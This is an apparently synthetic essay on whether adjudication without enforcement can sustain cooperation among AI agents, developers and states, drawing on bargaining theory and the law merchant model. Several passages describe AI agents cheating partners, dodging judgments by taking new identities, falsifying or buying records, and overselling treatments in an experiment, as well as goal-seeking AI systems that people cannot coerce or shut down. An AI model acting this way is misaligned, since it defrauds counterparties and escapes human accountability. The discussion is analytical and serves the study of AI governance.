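# Can Courts and Arbitration Keep Powerful AI Systems Cooperating?

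## What adjudication is, and which AI disputes it might settle

In adjudication, a third party settles a dispute by applying rules to facts and issuing a ruling meant to bind both sides. A national court can rely on police and bailiffs to enforce its rulings. The International Court of Justice in The Hague, which hears cases between states, has no officers to send if a losing government refuses to comply. An *unenforced ruling* is one that no body has the power to impose on a party that refuses it.

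Artificial intelligence is likely to produce disputes of both kinds. Companies now deploy AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan a task, act, and adjust to the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents that already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet. The first disputes will be between the companies that run such agents. Later ones may involve AI developers, states, or AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and some of these parties may be too strong for anyone to coerce.

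Adjudication is closely related to negotiation, mediation and policing, but differs from each. In negotiation the parties talk to each other and no outsider decides anything. Mediation adds an outsider, whom the Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty, describes as "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties to the dispute". Arbitrators and judges do impose a solution, which is how a United Nations lecture on the convention distinguishes them from mediators. Policing is the use of force to prevent or stop breaches, and a judge can decide cases where there are no police. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, also separates adjudication from enforcement by having a judicial branch interpret rules and settle disputes while other branches make and enforce the law.

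Arbitration is adjudication by judges whom the parties choose or agree on, usually for one case. Their ruling is called an *award*. A standing court has its judges in place before the dispute begins. Parties often like the control that arbitration gives them, but the panel usually dissolves after the award, so nobody remains to check whether the loser complies, and the next dispute may go to arbitrators with different views.

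### A dispute from beginning to end

Suppose that Harrow, a freight company, and Castell, an insurer, sell cargo insurance together. Each has an AI agent that manages the exchange of data. The companies are the agents' *principals*, the parties the agents act for. Harrow's agent sends delivery records, Castell's sends claims records, and both companies promise to use what they receive only for the joint product and to delete it after ninety days. In the fifth month, Harrow's agent flags some of Castell's quotes to a rival freight company because they seem to draw on Harrow's records. Castell's agent flags claims records still on Harrow's servers past the ninety-day limit. Both agents stop sending data, and each reports that the other side broke the agreement first.

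Deals like this one are fragile from the start. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the weakness to the fact that nobody can credibly promise not to exploit information after seeing it. Reid and colleagues point out that once data has reached another organisation, the sender can neither undo the transfer nor control what the receiving agent does next.

An arbitrator needs the parties' consent, which is best obtained before a dispute, because a company that expects to lose has little reason to agree to one afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations write agreements that name arbitrators, set standards of evidence, and allow a period for cancelling large commitments. Without an arbitration clause, each principal can keep insisting that its own agent behaved correctly.

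Evidence is harder, because Harrow and Castell each hold their own logs, and nobody can combine them into one account unless the firms set up shared identities and a tamper-evident common log beforehand. Each firm could sign its records cryptographically, but Reid and colleagues concede that a signature only commits the signer to the record and does not prove that the action took place. The agents probably checked little for themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which sorts the failures of agents with different principals into twenty types, reports that no agent verified a peer's factual claim on its own initiative, whatever the model or scenario. It may also be that nobody lied, because two organisations can attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline". Harrow's agent may have counted ninety days from the last transfer and Castell's from the first.

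The arbitrator then applies the agreement to the facts. Suppose the award requires Castell to pay two million dollars for misusing the records and Harrow to delete the claims data immediately. *Compliance* means doing what the ruling requires, whatever the motive. Castell will probably comply, because a national court can seize the money if it does not. If no court had power over Castell, it could refuse. It could also *exit*, which means withdrawing from the judge's jurisdiction or from the dealings that made the ruling matter.

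Castell might prefer to appeal. Arbitration usually leaves little room for that, whereas decisions of most national courts can be appealed to a higher court. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* provides for appellate agents that would treat hardware-signed audit trails as neutral ground truth. That trusts the audit trail too much, given what Reid and colleagues concede about signatures. An appeal that takes the signed record as true cannot correct a false entry in it.

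### Four kinds of party, and who can coerce them

Harrow and Castell are easy parties to judge because both are already subject to the law. How easy it is to judge other agents that act for principals depends on the setting. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can overrule or switch off any of them and needs no outside judge. Where several organisations work under agreed rules, a marketplace can suspend an agent and a court can fine its principal. The open internet has no central authority, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent with a bad record may return under a new identity. Coercion then fails even against a weak party, because nobody can find it.

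AI developers are companies, and their governments can fine them or close them down, but developers have no such power over one another. If a developer's own government shields it, or depends too heavily on its systems to act against it, the developer becomes a *powerful party*, meaning one that the adjudicator and its backers cannot coerce without unacceptable losses. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes two agreements that developers might make. They could train their separate systems in compatible ways to avoid ruinous conflict between them, or they could build one system jointly. Under the first agreement, a judge could hear a complaint that a developer had departed from the training rules.

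States that sign an agreement about AI have no authority above them to enforce it. Other states can impose sanctions or threaten force, but doing so also hurts them, and against a great power the harm may be more than any of them will accept. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on states racing to build superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds, mainly because the rivals cannot make binding promises.

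If AI systems pursue goals of their own, it is uncertain whether people could coerce them or they could coerce people. A developer can shut down or retrain a weak system. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, reason strategically and hold roughly human-level power. Such systems might pool money without a government's help, set up forces to protect one another, or run corporations large enough to rival states. Goldstein limits the analysis to a wide middle range of power, because bargaining models don't apply when one side is as dominant as humans are over ants. The same limits apply to courts, since nobody needs a court to deal with a system they can switch off, and a system that could take everything while losing almost nothing has little reason to appear before one.

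### Cooperation when nobody enforces it

We can state the basic problem exactly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose Harrow and Castell each decide every month whether to keep or break the data agreement. In each cell of the table, the first number is Harrow's gain and the second is Castell's.

| | Castell keeps | Castell breaks |
|---|---|---|
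| **Harrow keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Harrow breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Castell keeps the agreement, Harrow gains 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If Castell breaks it, Harrow gains 1 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. Harrow therefore does better by breaking the agreement whatever Castell does. Castell faces the same choice, so both break it and gain 1 each instead of 3. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and the outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Promises do not change this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that the players need a commitment device, which restricts their actions or penalises a breach. On its face, an unenforced ruling does neither.

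Repetition can change the result. Let the *discount factor*, δ, be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next round of dealings relative to this one. Suppose each company keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and from then on always breaks it. Keeping it brings 3 every month, worth 3/(1 − δ) in all. Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later month, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays as long as

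3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

A company that values next month at 90 per cent of this one will therefore cooperate. If it also thinks there is only an even chance that the dealings will last another month, its effective δ drops to 0.45 and it will cheat. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is also an equilibrium for both companies to always break the agreement.

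The calculation assumes that each side sees what the other did, but Harrow and Castell do not. Each believes that it is punishing a breach, and the exchange can collapse even if the quarrel began because they read a deadline differently. The most obvious role for a judge with no power to enforce rulings is to make a neutral finding on who did what, so that both of them, and other firms, would know whether punishment is due.

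Each side must also survive the other's cheating. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may not get peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead before the next round, and a ruling in his favour would then come too late.

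The dilemma would remain even if every agent served its principal faithfully, because the gains in the table belong to the principals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define conflict as any outcome, when interests are partly opposed, that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This includes lawsuits, wars and exhausted fisheries. They argue that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

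### Why rational parties fight at a loss

Since a fight destroys value, two parties who foresee its result should both prefer to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p and the two sides' costs, as shares of the prize, are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. That range always exists if war is costly, neither party is risk-seeking, and the prize is divisible.

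One reason states miss a peaceful bargain is *private information*. If both states feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. Talking does not easily fix this, because a weak state gains by claiming to be strong. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. Fearon notes that economists explain costly lawsuits the same way, by what each side privately knows about the strength of its case.

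A third party can help here even if it cannot enforce its decisions. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models disputes between states and finds that mediators who can only recommend may be as effective as arbitrators who can enforce. For this to hold, the mediator must collect information in confidence and make recommendations that do not reveal to a strong party that its opponent is weak. Judges are less able to do this because they usually have to give reasons, and a ruling based on rules and facts leaves them less freedom to hide what one side disclosed. A private arbitration hearing would be closer to the model than a public court hearing.

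Researchers disagree about whether AI makes the information problem better or worse. Goldstein expects it to be worse between AI systems and humans, since people find AI capabilities hard to measure and the systems hard to interpret. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on AI systems with general abilities, Clifton suggests that two systems might ease the problem by copying themselves, letting the copies inspect one another, and having them send back only the information a bargain requires. But Clifton also thinks that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build such arrangements, and a court would matter most for those systems.

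A second cause is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides want a bargain but at least one will have reason to break it later. The gunslingers have this problem, and Fearon's model shows when states do. Suppose that in the $100 example whichever side attacks first wins three times out of four. Attacking first is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side. A peaceful settlement would have to give each side at least $55, or $110 in total, but there is only $100 to divide. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out every settlement, since even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable settlements. An expected shift of power creates a similar problem, because a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms.

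How much a judge can help with commitment depends on what happens after a breach. If the parties will deal with each other again, or with others who hear of the ruling, a cheater can lose future business when a judge finds a breach. If one successful breach leaves the cheater with no future dealings to protect, only a mechanism set up beforehand could help. The loser must also be committed to accepting the ruling. Clifton imagines two countries that draw lots for a holy site they cannot divide. After the draw, the loser has no reason to concede unless something already binds it to the result. The loser would be in the same position if a court awarded the whole site to the other side.

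According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), prominent scholars hold that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of information or commitment problems. Clifton adds *miscoordination*, in which several peaceful outcomes exist and the parties aim at different ones. For example, each may have committed in advance to accept only certain terms, without knowing what the other would demand. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would miss a peaceful outcome if coordination were the only problem, because they could talk. This is convincing when both prefer the same outcome. It is less convincing in a game from the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, in which two friends want to attend a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. According to the essay, greater intelligence does not remove this difficulty, and even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev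 could not have been sure of avoiding the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Judges are well suited to resolving miscoordination, because a ruling makes one of the available outcomes a focal point, the one each side expects the other to expect. But any rule for choosing among outcomes favours somebody, so AI systems that disagree about the outcome may also disagree about the rule. The same essay calls these "incompatibility problems all the way down". AI systems may disagree about the choice of judge for the same reason. The essay suggests that developers may find it easier to agree than their more far-sighted successors will, because developers do not yet know which arrangement would favour them. If so, the best time to agree on a judge for AI systems is before anyone can predict the rulings.

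## How a judge without force can make cheating costly

Harrow and Castell can punish each other because they deal every month. Two traders who meet only once cannot, but *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how a judge's finding that one of them cheated can still matter after the cheat has gone home. The judge in the paper's model keeps records but cannot seize property or arrest anyone. Self-interested traders still deal honestly with strangers, report cheats and pay the damages the judge awards, provided that the costs and gains satisfy a single inequality.

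The model was inspired by the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often sold from samples and promised to deliver the goods later. If a merchant from a distant city broke such a promise after the fair closed, the fair's judges had little power over him.

### What traders need to know about one another

Each deal in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1, the unit in which every other quantity is measured. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, each earns 0, the same as if they had not traded.

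Suppose first that everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. Traders deal honestly by default, but they cheat any partner who broke the rules in the previous round. The offender has to put up with this and deal honestly in return, after which the community treats the matter as closed. Cheating then brings an extra α − 1 today. Tomorrow a stranger delivers the punishment, and the offender loses β instead of earning 1. Honesty pays if

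δ(1 + β) ≥ α − 1.

The offender must also prefer taking the punishment to dodging it. Dodging saves β now but brings the same punishment a round later, so the second requirement is δ(1 + β) ≥ β. With α = 2 and β = 1, both requirements become δ ≥ 1/2. This works even if no two traders ever meet again. The punisher acts out of self-interest rather than a grudge, because cheating a partner who is bound to be honest is profitable.

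To show what can happen when traders know nothing about each other's past deals, Milgrom and colleagues imagine two endless lines of traders moving past each other in opposite directions, so that each pair meets only once. Nothing a trader does today can change how the next partner behaves, so cheating goes unpunished, and in the only equilibrium everyone cheats every time. Other patterns of meeting can support honesty among traders who lack this information, but small disturbances are enough to destroy it.

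Long-distance trade is closer to the second case, since a merchant in Genoa cannot know whether two strangers kept their bargain in Troyes. Telling every trader how all the others had behaved would restore honesty, but it would be very expensive. Traders would also need a reason to look up a partner's past, since doing so mostly protects other people, and victims would need a reason to spend time and money reporting a loss they may never recover.

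### The six stages of a deal

The model deals with both problems by adding a judge, whom Milgrom and colleagues call the law merchant. Each deal now has six stages.

1. **Query.** Before dealing, each trader may pay the judge to look up the partner. The judge reports only whether the partner has an unpaid judgment, and both traders learn that the query took place.
2. **Trade.** Each trader chooses to be honest or to cheat.
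3. **Appeal.** A victim may complain to the judge at some personal cost, but only after having made a query at the first stage.
4. **Judgment.** The judge awards damages if the complainant was honest and the partner cheated. The model assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.
5. **Voluntary payment.** The loser decides whether to pay. Refusing costs nothing at the time.
6. **Public record.** The judge enters any unpaid judgment in a permanent record, which later partners can consult.

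A trader in good standing always makes the query. If both traders have made it and neither has an unpaid judgment, they deal honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which in practice means they refuse to trade. A trader who is cheated appeals to the judge, and whoever loses the case pays the judgment.

The arrangement depends on the rule that only traders who query may appeal. A trader who skips the query has no protection, and the partner will cheat because he knows this. Traders therefore look up their partners out of self-interest, and so learn whom to boycott. The fee also gives the judge an income in years without disputes.

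Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, considers how little information traders need the most surprising part of the result. They need to know only whether a partner has unpaid damages, not the partner's history or even what the dispute was about. A cheat who has paid the damages therefore looks the same to them as someone who never cheated.

### The law merchant condition

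This behaviour is an equilibrium if and only if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)],

where "max" means the larger of the two terms in brackets. This is the *law merchant condition*. The right-hand column gives the values in the most demanding example in the 1990 paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Gain from cheating an honest partner, when honest trade earns 1 | 7 |
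| δ | Discount factor from one deal to the next | 0.9 |
| Q | Cost of a query | 0.33 |
| C | Victim's cost of appealing | 3 |
| J | Damages that reach the victim | 3 |
| f(J) | What it costs the loser to deliver J | 6 |
| f(C) | What it would cost the loser to deliver an award of exactly C | 6 |

The loser's cost f(J) can exceed J because transferring wealth may waste some of it. For example, a merchant who must sell land quickly to pay a debt loses more than the creditor gains.

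Each part of the condition comes from one decision, the last of which is whether the loser pays the judgment. A loser who pays gives up f(J) now but keeps a clean record, which brings 1 − Q from every later deal, worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today. A loser who refuses saves the money but never trades profitably again, since every later partner will find the unpaid judgment. Paying is better if f(J) is no greater than the value of the future deals. This inequality is the left-hand side of the condition, and it limits how much a judge without force can make anyone pay.

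The victim, who expects the loser to pay, will appeal if J is at least C, which means the loser's cost, f(J), is at least f(C). Before that, a trader deciding whether to cheat compares 1 − Q from honesty with α − Q − f(J) from cheating and then paying. Honesty is at least as good if f(J) ≥ α − 1. The penalty f(J) must therefore be at least as large as both f(C) and α − 1. A query is worth making if Q is no more than 1, which is always true when the rest of the condition holds.

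Raising the penalty can therefore backfire. If it goes above the ceiling, the loser will not pay. The victim foresees this and does not appeal, so the judge never hears of the offence and the cheat keeps a clean record.

In the example, cheating earns 7, honest trade earns 1, and half of any wealth is lost in transfer. The penalty must cost the loser at least 7 − 1 = 6 to remove the gain from cheating. The victim must also receive at least 3 to make an appeal worthwhile, which again costs the loser 6. The ceiling on the penalty is 0.67 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.03, so the system barely works. However, the award covers only the cost of the appeal and none of the victim's original loss, which is more than 5 under the model's assumptions.

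If δ falls to 0.85, the ceiling drops to 0.67 × 0.85/0.15 = 3.8, and a loser will no longer pay 6. Reducing the penalty to 3.8 would not help, because a cheat would gain 6 and pay back only 3.8, while the victim would receive 1.9 after spending 3 on the appeal. No award works, so the traders go back to cheating each other.

When the condition holds, nobody cheats and nobody appeals. The only running cost is Q, so each trader earns 1 − Q per deal. Such a court could have an empty docket because it was working well. The result depends on an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues show that the prospect of losing fees can deter one form of extortion, but Guha argues in *Collusion at Champagne* that the model is vulnerable to collusion.

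### Were there private judges at Champagne?

Milgrom and colleagues called their model a stylisation, but many economists and legal scholars have cited it as evidence that merchants once built international trade without state courts. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reviewed the historical evidence and concluded that "there were no private judges". The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and by the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal the wardens' decisions to higher princely courts, or take their cases to town and church courts instead. One priory's court in Provins was known for quick judgments and modest fees.

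The wardens had much less power over a debtor who had left Champagne. From about 1260 they wrote to the authorities wherever the debtor was staying, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie found many cases where this failed. London put the wardens off for seven years. Florence replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban.

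But the fairs had flourished for eighty years before the wardens began using bans to collect commercial debts. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid in that period because a debtor who fled could avoid the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, and no other market in Europe offered the same opportunities. Merchants would pay as long as future trade at the fairs was worth more than what they would gain by fleeing.

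That is the reasoning behind the left-hand side of the law merchant condition. The theorem still holds, because it states what would follow from certain assumptions, whether or not they held in Champagne. But it has lost its best-known historical example, and exclusion worked differently there. In the model, each trader looks up the partner and refuses to deal with a defaulter. At Champagne, a defaulter who came back risked arrest, so other merchants did not have to check. Milgrom and colleagues come close to saying this in their conclusion, where they note that the fairs controlled entry and jailed cheats. The history therefore supports a narrower claim than the model does, that a court can collect from people beyond its reach if it controls access to a market they want to return to. The operator of an online marketplace has that kind of control over its accounts.

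A ban from a market is also a weaker threat when the market is less worth returning to. France annexed Champagne in 1285, and in 1297 royal officials arrested Flemish merchants at the Champagne fairs and confiscated their goods. Edwards and Ogilvie report that tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

Evidence from ordinary lending also counts against relying on reputation alone. According to Kadens, in *What Kept Pre-Modern Credit Networks Afloat?*, lenders in pre-modern Europe demanded pledges, sureties and penalty bonds, and used debtors' prisons to pressure borrowers' families and friends. The article it summarizes, Kadens (2015), gives many examples of cheats who went on doing business very successfully. However, *The Maghribi traders*, a reply to Edwards and Ogilvie about a different group of medieval merchants, argues that institutions without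 state coercion can support sophisticated exchange. Both positions could be right if reputation was useful in most places but enough by itself in only a few.

### Why state courts took over

Milgrom and colleagues attribute the later dominance of state courts to lower costs. When a state can seize a debtor's property, traders don't have to pay to look up every partner, and they save more as the volume of trade grows.

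In *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, Masten and Prüfer (2014) give more weight to who trades with whom. They place traders around a circle, where distance can stand for geography or for differences in knowledge and resources. Nearby traders meet more often and hear more about each other, so their community can punish cheating. Courts can impose heavier penalties, but they are worse at establishing what happened, and a small claim may not justify the cost of a lawsuit. Community enforcement therefore works well when the most valuable partners are fairly close, and courts become more useful as distant partners become more valuable.

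Masten and Prüfer connect this shift to shipbuilding. The largest early medieval merchant ships carried less than 75 tons. By 1600 the largest carried at least 500 tons in northern Europe and more than 1,000 in the Mediterranean, which made it profitable to ship even timber and grain over long distances. On this account, state courts could have displaced merchant courts without becoming any better. Masten and Prüfer add that states could have enforced merchants' contracts long before they did. A legal treatise of about 1188 records that the English king's court did not customarily protect private agreements.

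They also looked for evidence that merchants ostracised people who defied merchant courts, and found surprisingly little. They acknowledge that this is hard to interpret, because if the threat of ostracism always worked, merchants would never have needed to carry it out.

In their model, state courts can weaken any judge who relies on reputation. A trader who knows that a state court will make a former cheat behave has no reason to avoid the cheat. The cheat then loses less business, and the community's punishment becomes weaker. Suppose that Castell ignores an award that no state court will enforce. Firms that can enforce their own contracts with Castell in court may keep dealing with it, which would reduce the pressure on Castell to obey the award.

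### The condition applied to AI agents

AI should greatly reduce some of the costs in the condition. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is sharply reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. An agent could look up a judgment automatically before every deal, and the judge could collect much of the evidence without human help.

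How much this would help follows from rearranging the condition. If m is the larger of α − 1 and f(C), some workable award exists when

δ ≥ m/(m + 1 − Q).

In the base example this gives 6/6.67, or 0.90. Free queries would reduce it to 6/7, about 0.86, which is still too high for the traders with a δ of 0.85. Free appeals and lossless payments would not reduce it further, because the gain from cheating alone keeps m at 6. Cheap information makes a reputation system less expensive to run, but it cannot make up for a large gain from cheating.

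Fast repetition looks more promising. Suppose a firm values profits a year from now at 90 per cent of profits today. With one deal a year, δ is 0.9, and with one a day it is about 0.9997. If Q stays at 0.33, the ceiling then rises from 6 to about 2,300 times the profit on a single deal. Some of this increase is only a change of units. If the firm has split the same yearly profit into 365 parts, the ceiling is still worth a little over six years' profit. The benefit is that each partner risks less at a time, so there is less to gain from cheating in any one deal.

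This protection works only if the judge rules quickly enough. An agent that can make a deal every second might cheat thousands of partners before the first judgment appears on its record, and the relevant α would then be the total it took from all of them. Even fast judgments do little to deter an agent that expects its dealings to end soon.

A good reputation can itself create a large one-off gain from cheating. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that attracts more business as its record improves and can at any point steal part of what customers have entrusted to it. In their simulations the agent earns a fee of 6 per cent and could steal 70 per cent. If it handles 100 dollars in each period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, its honest fees are worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 dollars in total, which is less than the 70 it could steal now. If δ is 0.95, they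 are worth 120 dollars. When reputation changes slowly, customers who favour an agent with a better record therefore make it more tempted to steal from them in the first case and less tempted in the second.

For a powerful party, α could be even larger. If queries are free and appeals are cheap, the condition reduces to δ ≥ (α − 1)/α, so a gain of a thousand times the normal profit requires a δ of at least 0.999.

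The model also assumes that a trader cannot change names, but Reid and colleagues expect some agents to return under new identities. Suppose a new name costs k and partners trust it as much as any other. A trader who loses a case can then either pay f(J) to clear the old name or pay k for a new one, and will pay the award only if f(J) ≤ k. In the base example, the system fails once a new name costs less than 6. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents a lasting identifier within the protocol but does not necessarily tie it to a verified person or company.

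Partners can raise k by being wary of newcomers. In simulations by Gatta and colleagues, agents had reason to steal in fewer situations when theft forced them to start again with almost no record than when they could keep their old identity with a lower score. But this wariness also puts honest newcomers through a lean period.

Records can fail in other ways. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents might erase or falsify their records, and asks whether agents should be able to sell them to one another. If they could, a clean record would no longer be evidence of honesty, because its holder might have bought it. Records may also stay within one marketplace. Milgrom and colleagues say a weakness of their model is that it does not explain how news of a trader's dishonesty in one place reached another. An agent with an unpaid judgment on one platform could move to another that does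 not check the first platform's records.

Even a perfect register contains only the cheating that somebody notices. Kadens argues in *Cheating Pays* that reputation may deter a merchant from a big fraud but not necessarily from small ones that are hard to discover. An experiment with language models suggests that reputation can also change the form of bad conduct. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents acted as experts who sold treatments to customers. Among the efficiency-focused agents, those with a reputation at stake undertreated customers less often and overcharged them less, but sold them unnecessary treatment more often.

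Whether a bad record deters cheating also depends on who bears the loss. If an agent works for a company, the company loses future business and can replace or retrain the agent, so a bad record can deter the company even if the agent is indifferent to punishment. An AI system acting for itself would have to value its own future dealings and change its behaviour to protect them. Kolt (2026), writing about the law of agency, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

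Finally, the boycott has to hold even when others would like to deal with the outcast. In the model, traders lose nothing by refusing, because a trader with an unpaid judgment is certain to cheat. But the outcast cheats only because the partner is going to cheat too. If both believed that the next deal would be honest, both would gain from it, and no later partner would punish the one who broke the boycott. Traders would be strongly tempted to make an exception for a developer whose systems everyone used. They can see from the judge's record who has refused to pay, but the record deters nobody unless traders also expect one another to act on it.

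## How a ruling works by settling expectations

The law merchant makes losers pay by putting their later trade at risk. A ruling can also change behaviour between parties who will never trade again, if both want above all to avoid a clash. The economist Thomas Schelling described a bystander who steps into a jammed intersection and starts directing traffic. The bystander has no official standing and cannot fine anyone. Drivers obey anyway, because a driver who sees the bystander wave another car forward expects that car to move and would rather wait than collide with it.

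In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argues that a judge's ruling can make one way of ending a dispute the focal point. If each side knows that the other has heard the ruling, each can predict what the other will do and act accordingly. McAdams accepts that sanctions and respect for courts also produce compliance, and claims only that a ruling would have some effect without them.

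### How people find a focal point

Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. In a later experiment that McAdams describes, researchers asked people to name a flower. 35 per cent said "rose" when the answer did not affect their pay, compared with 67 per cent when they earned more for matching an unseen partner. Many people who first thought of another flower evidently worked out that their partner would probably say "rose".

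A message from an outsider makes matching much easier. In a game with three equally good ways to coordinate, a suggestion from the experimenters raised the success rate from 40 to 98 per cent. Those players had no conflict of interest, but parties to a dispute do. Schelling tried a case closer to a dispute, asking subjects to imagine that one person had lost $16 and another had found it. Both would get nothing unless they separately wrote down shares that agreed. Just before they wrote, a respected mediator proposed $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. Every subject accepted. The exercise was informal and the money imaginary, but the result suggests that people will take the smaller share when the alternative is to get nothing.

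### A dispute that neither side wants to fight over

Suppose Harrow and Castell have stopped selling their joint insurance and both want to keep its brand name. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to insist on the name or yield. If both insist, they sell rival products under one name and drive customers away. If both yield, they share the name under a licence. Each cell of the table shows Harrow's gain first, then Castell's.

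| | Castell yields | Castell insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Harrow yields** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Harrow insists** | 4, 0 | −4, −4 |

Game theorists call this game *hawk-dove* or *chicken*. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm's best choice depends on what the other does. Castell should yield if Harrow will insist, because 0 is better than −4, and should insist if Harrow will yield, because 4 is better than 2. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one firm insists and the other yields, and each firm prefers the one in which it insists.

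If nothing favours either outcome, each firm has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability that the other firm insists. Insisting then earns −4p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 8p on average, and yielding earns 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. These are equal when p = 1/3, so in a third equilibrium each firm insists a third of the time. Both insist in one case in nine, and each earns 4/3 on average.

Now suppose a judge with no enforcement power awards the name to Harrow. If Castell expects Harrow to insist, Castell yields. If Harrow expects Castell to yield, Harrow insists, and they no longer clash. Castell does not have to be certain, because it will yield if it thinks the probability that Harrow will insist is above 1/3. Harrow would have insisted a third of the time without the ruling, so even a slight rise in Castell's estimate is enough. In theory, then, a very weak signal can settle the dispute,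 but an equally weak signal in the other direction can undo that.

Castell gets 0, whereas without a ruling it would have averaged 4/3. It obeys because defying the ruling would now leave it with even less. Before the ruling, both firms had reason to go to the judge, because each could expect 2 on average if they had even chances of winning.

The judge cannot settle the dispute by telling both firms to yield. Each would get 2 if both obeyed, but a firm that expected the other to obey would insist and get 4. A compromise holds only if neither side can gain by breaking it while the other keeps to it.

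Medieval Iceland had something like this arrangement. For several hundred years its courts decided disputes and set penalties, but no police or sheriffs carried out the judgments. A winner whose opponent refused to comply had to rally relatives and use force. A judgment made it easier for the winner to find allies, and easier for the loser's friends to stay out of the fight. McAdams's explanation is that everyone expected the winner to fight for the judgment and the loser to back down. But the case does not isolate the effect of expectations, because a judgment that brought the winner more allies also made the winner more likely to win the fight.

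Ginsburg and McAdams applied the theory to states in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (William & Mary Law Review, 2004). They found that states were most likely to comply with International Court of Justice decisions in cases that required coordination, where the theory predicts a ruling should matter. A border dispute can be such a case if both governments would rather lose a strip of land than fight over it.

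### Coins, judges and facts

A public coin toss could also prevent the clash, just as a judge can. Harrow and Castell could let heads mean that Harrow keeps the name. If each expects the other to follow the coin, neither gains by ignoring it. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which correlated random messages from an outside source direct the players' choices (Milchtaich, 2014, *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*).

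The messages can also be private. Suppose a mediator chooses at random among three outcomes: only Harrow insists, only Castell insists, or both yield. The mediator then tells each firm only its own part. A firm told to yield considers the other equally likely to insist or yield, so it obeys, because yielding earns it 1 on average and insisting earns it 0. The loser of a public ruling gets nothing, and a court that publishes its decisions cannot use this method to give the loser more.

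Neither calculation explains why each firm should expect the other to follow this particular coin or mediator. McAdams answers that people follow the message that stands out, and that legal decisions often stand out for three reasons. They tend to get publicity, they differ visibly from private opinions, and judges whose rulings people follow gain a reputation for predicting what people will do, which gives people more reason to follow the next ruling. A new tribunal starts without that reputation, so its early cases matter a great deal.

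*The Expressive Power of Adjudication* (McAdams, 2005) combines focal points and correlated equilibria with signals. Parties may conflict because the facts are unclear or because a rule they both accept is ambiguous, and a judge can clarify either. Harrow and Castell had such a conflict when they counted the ninety days from different transfers.

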